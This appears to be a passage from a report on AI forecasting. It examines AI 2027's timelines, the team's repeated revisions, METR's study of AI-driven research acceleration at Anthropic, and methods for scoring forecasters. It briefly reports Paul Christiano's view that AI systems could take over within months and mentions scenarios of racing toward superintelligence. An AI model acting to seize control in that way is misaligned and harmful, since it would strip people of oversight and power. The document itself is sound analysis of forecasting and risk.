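Researchers could shorten the wait by giving a system only old information and asking it about events that have since happened. Developers already do this over short periods. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims of parity based on such tests, because later information often leaks into them, and a model trained on text about the 2020s can't easily exclude that information when asked to forecast from 2000.

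AI systems that make forecasts also seem to share people's blind spot about AI. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when a system is asked to assume AI will advance very fast, it raises its estimates on every question about AI without really working out what else would follow.

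## AI 2027 and its revisions

Most members of forecasting panels never publish their full reasoning. But in April 2025, five people published *AI 2027*, a story, with dates and numbers, of how AI would develop through 2027 and beyond (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They called it their best guess and gave "predictive accuracy" as their goal. Before publishing it, they ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

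In the story, the AI agents of mid-2025 order food and edit spreadsheets, but bungle many tasks. Late that year, a fictional company called OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world, for a model that takes 200 times as much computation to train as GPT-4. During 2027, AI goes from doing all of the company's coding to being superintelligent. The story then has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race.

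Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI and had written a similar forecast in 2021. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, says that he got nearly everything right, with some exceptions. For example, he expected America to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. This is a friendly review, since the site belongs to Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

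The title suggests more certainty than the authors had. In November 2025 they added a note to explain that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander's launch post was already subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But many readers took the title as a definite prediction. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), a press article reposted on a blog, claims that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the story, AI has not yet reached superintelligence by then.

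### A curve that reaches infinity

AI 2027 based its dates partly on a model of how METR's time horizon for software tasks would grow. The model estimated when the horizon would be long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does a company's programming much faster than its best programmers. If each doubling of the horizon takes the same time, growth is exponential. AI 2027 also gave weight to a "superexponential" version in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

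The forum writer titotal, who later criticised the wording of the LEAP survey, argued that this assumption largely determined the result. Suppose that the first doubling takes d months and that each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The time needed for n doublings is

d(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1,

which never exceeds 10d. If d is four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its length today.

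AI's present abilities therefore make surprisingly little difference to the forecast. If a superhuman coder is ten doublings away, it arrives after 26 months. If today's systems were 64 times worse, it would be 16 doublings away and arrive after 33 months, only seven months later. Under exponential growth, the same gap would delay it by two years. In AI 2027's model, with the other inputs at their median values, the superexponential version gave January 2027 and the exponential version September 2028.

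*AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replies that an AI able to outperform people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually bend upwards if such an AI is ever to exist. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or how sharp it will be. Kokotajlo himself doubted that the faster growth since 2024 was the start of the bend. He thought companies had sped up progress by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and that they could not keep expanding it at that rate.

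His date still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. Assuming exponential growth and leaving his other inputs unchanged moved his date for full automation of coding from 2029 to 2034. If he also assumed that the horizon doubled about every four months, as it had recently, the date was 2030.

The December model replaced the old one and moved the central date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The team attributed the five years to these changes:

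| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about how time horizons grow | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Recognising that experiments need computing power | About 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the five came from time horizons growing more slowly than the team had expected. Most of the rest came from changes to the model. The team had not realised that the old version assumed research never gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The old version also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime.

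Eli Lifland, another co-author, had partly allowed for such mistakes. In April 2025 the old model's median was December 2028, but he had set his own at 2030 in case there were errors he hadn't found. He made the same kind of adjustment in December 2025, when the new model's median for full coding automation was late 2030 and his own was mid-2032.

Newspapers reported all this as a large retreat. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects to articles in the Guardian, the Independent and elsewhere because they compared the old mode with the new median, which makes a forecast seem to move later even if nobody has changed their mind. The articles also presented dates based on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's. The team admits that it had not displayed its old medians prominently. A like-for-like comparison gives a smaller change, since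 Lifland's own median moved by about two years. The newspapers still had the direction right, since eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

### Grading 2025 at 65%

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the scenario's first year with what happened. For each numerical prediction, it estimates the actual pace of progress as a multiple of the scenario's pace. A multiple of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long. The table gives some of the comparisons.

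| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The valuation took six months from publication in April, instead of the scenario's two, so it moved at about a third of the predicted speed. The time horizon has two figures because the team originally published a graph with a mistake in it. Progress was on schedule against the curve the model should have produced, but well behind the published one.

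The graders averaged the multiples by category, got results ranging from 58% to 66%, and summarised them as roughly 65%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. They consider this second method worse, but the gap shows how much a single figure for the pace of events depends on how they group the evidence.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, sometimes generously. For example, the scenario had coding agents taking instructions through the workplace programs Slack and Teams. They doubted this was very common but thought the prediction was right in spirit because people were using agents more independently. They also published a spreadsheet of the numerical grades, which lets others check them.

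In the scenario, the rise to superintelligence starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33 months. At 65% of that speed, it would start after 32 months, in December 2027, and end after 51 months, in the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July they added a note that the pace was closer to 75%, based on new data, and by August the team's estimate was 70% to 90%.

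### Three moves in the other direction

In the spring, the team began moving its dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new medians for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The table also includes the later forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

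| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Some of the April change came from new measurements. Time horizons had kept growing quickly, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to four. But he also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, this judgement alone made his forecast about six months earlier.

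Neither milestone has a clear test. One reader of the April update asked how anyone would know when a company had an automated coder, since no company is likely to face the choice in the definition. SAR has the same problem. An executive might honestly say she would rather keep the AI systems, while her head of research disagreed, and both could be wrong about what would happen if the staff left.

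### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November change came mainly from one report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. Anthropic did not pay them but let them use its models for free. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staffing and research methods, and interviewed about 15 employees.

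METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had previously reported a figure of 1.7 for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

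METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate. AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for METR's other figures.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Speed-up caused by AI, at 80% |
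|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Its 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 1.2 to 2.6 |

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration isn't real. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would distort the comparison without affecting Anthropic's own rate. Infobae adds that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow.

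The 80% figure is less well supported than the 1.9 figure because it rests on judgement. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but that doesn't establish what did. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Members of the team also disagreed with one another, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

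Readers can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

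Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. His argument is reasonable, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about the most important evidence.

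### What a doubling requires of the researchers

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, gives a rough calculation. AI capabilities depend on training compute and algorithms. If each contributed half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra thinks 2.5 to three times is reasonable, but she uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

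Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of each. Without more computing power, tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Because discoveries also become harder to find, she thinks the figure may be about ten by now.

That is close to the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is suggestive, but METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence because they came from quick, informal polls. Cotra's result also depends heavily on her assumptions. If AI had caused only a 1.3-fold speed-up and algorithms had contributed half of past progress, algorithms would be improving 1.6 times as fast and labour would need to rise about 2.6-fold, before allowing for discoveries becoming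 harder.

Her larger concern is that better AI could speed up research, which would give researchers still better AI sooner. She says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in this finding.

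### "In 2027 after all"

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected SAR to arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario shows it doing five months later. They had written the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

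The update's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits both the condition and the probability, so people who misread the first title could easily misread this one.

The team got July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement, late 2027 by extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated, and mid-2028 from employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them. It also reran its December model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median date for SAR in those futures was February 2027.

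Most of these results depend on data from one company, and several depend on METR's interpretation of that data, so they are not fully independent confirmation. If AI's contribution is 1.3 instead of 1.7, several of the dates would move later together.

Rerunning the model also meant keeping the futures it had rated very unlikely and using them to predict what would happen next. Only three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. This approach is sound if the model has the right structure and only its inputs were wrong. The team doesn't know whether that is true, because it looked for an explanation of the miss and could not reach strong conclusions.

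If METR's estimate is right, a forecast of 4% gets a log score of ln 0.04 = −3.2, compared with −0.69 for a forecast of 50%, which gave the actual outcome more than 12 times the probability. If there had been no such speed-up, the 4% forecast would have scored −0.04, only 0.65 better than the 50% forecast. A forecaster who says 4% therefore needs about four successes to make up for one such miss.

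The penalty deserves less weight for two reasons. First, the team chose the threshold of 1.7 after seeing METR's result, and one result in 25 will fall in the top 4% of even a well-calibrated forecaster's range. Second, the event may not have happened. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3, which would make AI's contribution about 1.2. In that case, 4% would have been a good forecast.

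An unlikely result should also make a forecaster question the measurement. Suppose a speed-up of at least 1.7 had a 4% chance beforehand, and METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it was not. After the report, the chance that the speed-up is real is only 25%. If METR would report a false speed-up only 2% of the time, the chance is 63%. The team evidently trusted METR a good deal, or had other reasons to think its earlier 4% estimate was too low.

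### Who was surprised, and who wasn't convinced

Responding to METR's report, the blogger thezvi argued that 4% had been too low all along. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5x, and company staff had been warning people for months. He reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

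Even so, he was more cautious than *AI 2027* about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the default. By contrast, Paul Christiano, who proposed the four-year test for a gradual transition, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants developers to pause, according to thezvi.

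Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the most detailed objection. It compares the forecasts with data on the work that people inside OpenAI and Google give to AI. At OpenAI, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, and those in the *AI 2027* forecast are more than 100 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecast implied.

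Naam acknowledges that AI 2027 predicted real work would be harder than benchmarks, but not by this much. His figures are compatible with METR's main finding. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, and an assistant that can be trusted with 15 minutes of work at a time could still save a researcher many hours a week. His evidence weakens the SAR forecast more, because an AI that replaces every researcher must do long, messy projects without help.

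He also disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. He says part of Anthropic's progress came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute as the explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But if those inputs explain most of the acceleration, 80% is too high. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible because the hidden evidence might have answered this question.

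### Good updating, or a way to avoid being wrong?

In December the team moved its dates later, and it then moved them earlier three times in 11 months. The number of revisions alone is little evidence of how good its forecasts are. Critics could say that the team will always have a recent forecast that looks reasonable, but a forecaster who ignored METR's report to seem consistent would be worse.

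In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote down what would change his mind. He would expect AI sooner if time horizons kept growing at the same pace, or if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He also wanted better data on how much AI speeds up programming. The later revisions relied on evidence of this kind, so he wasn't choosing his standards after the fact to suit the news.

But Kokotajlo also wrote in the same post that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and planned to revise his forecast in one to three months. He already expected to move it earlier, and a forecaster who uses evidence well would have done so immediately.

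A fixed question makes this easier to check. Take the chance that SAR exists by the end of 2027. If a forecaster starts at probability p and uses evidence well, the squares of all their later changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should add up on average to

p(1 − p).

If someone's forecast starts at 20%, the squares of its later changes should add up to 0.16 on average. Suppose the forecast drops to 10%, rises to 25% and then to 60%, and goes to 100% when SAR arrives. The squared changes are 0.01, 0.0225, 0.1225 and 0.16, which total 0.315, about twice the expected amount. One such case doesn't show that the forecaster overreacted, because surprising things happen. If the total were twice the expected amount over 50 unrelated questions, the forecaster would clearly be overreacting to news.

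By contrast, someone who merely postpones a prediction every year would give each deadline a substantial chance, lower that chance as the date approached, and then move on to a later date. A full record of their forecasts would show that, over many deadlines, their predictions failed more often than the stated probabilities implied, even if the latest forecast always sounded sensible.

Scoring every version also prevents a late correction from erasing an early mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR by the end of 2027 a 15% chance for 19 months and then 60% for 14 months. If SAR arrives at the end of those 33 months, the 60% forecast alone has a Brier score of 0.16, but the average over the whole period is 0.48. Someone who had said 40% throughout would have scored 0.36.

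The *AI 2027* team makes this kind of scoring easier than most forecasters do by keeping dated versions of its forecasts online. But it has changed its main milestone from a superhuman coder to an automated coder and then to SAR, so its headline dates are not successive forecasts of the same event. A reader of the April update asked the team to show how its full probability distributions had changed over time. Critics would need that history for a milestone whose definition stayed fixed.

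### If the companies slow down

All the November forecasts of SAR in 2027 assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If that condition holds and SAR has not arrived by January 2028, the forecasts were wrong, and people can score their probabilities. A substantial deliberate slowdown would leave the forecasts unscored, because their condition would not have been met.

The team has not defined "substantial." Amodei called in September for the industry to slow its work. If the companies respond with a two-month pause and SAR arrives in February 2028, the team could say that its forecast would have been correct without the pause, and a critic could say that two months is not substantial. The team could avoid this argument by setting a minimum length now and naming the companies that have to take part.

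It could also forecast the other case. If SAR in 2027 has a 60% chance without a slowdown and 10% with one, and a slowdown has a 40% chance, the overall chance is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%.

Anyone can score that figure in January 2028, whatever the companies do. It would also be more useful to people who have to plan for what is likely to happen.

Discarding the slowdown cases can distort a forecaster's record even when everyone agrees on the definition, because companies are more likely to slow down if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Suppose that without intervention, SAR would arrive in 2027 in 60% of possible futures. Companies slow down in half of those futures, but in only a tenth of the others. SAR then arrives in 2027 in 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.36) = 45% of the futures without a slowdown. A forecaster who correctly said 60% about a world without intervention would look overconfident,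 because many of the futures in which SAR would have arrived in 2027 were discarded.

The forecast may itself slow AI development. AI 2027 stated in 2025 that it was not recommending anything, but in November 2026 the forecasters used their new dates to call for a pause or a substantially slower pace. If governments and companies agree because of the warning, SAR may not arrive in 2027. The forecast would then look much like a false alarm, even though the warning had worked.

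A forecaster who wants to give an accurate unconditional probability has to allow for the forecast's own effect on the outcome. Suppose that SAR has a 70% chance if nobody hears the forecast, and that every ten points in the announced probability lower the real one by five because people take more precautions. Announcing 70% would then reduce the real chance to 35%. An announced probability p is accurate only if p = 0.7 − 0.5p, which gives about 47%.

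A forecast could also bring SAR closer, because rivals who read that one company's AI has doubled its rate of progress may invest more to catch up. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, so the team can't calculate a self-consistent forecast for 2027 as neatly as in the example.

It can still make forecasts that come due before any slowdown has much effect. For instance, it could publish the speed-up it expects METR to find if METR repeats its study of Anthropic in spring 2027. A result close to 1.3 would count heavily against the November forecast, even if the companies had agreed to pause by the end of the year.
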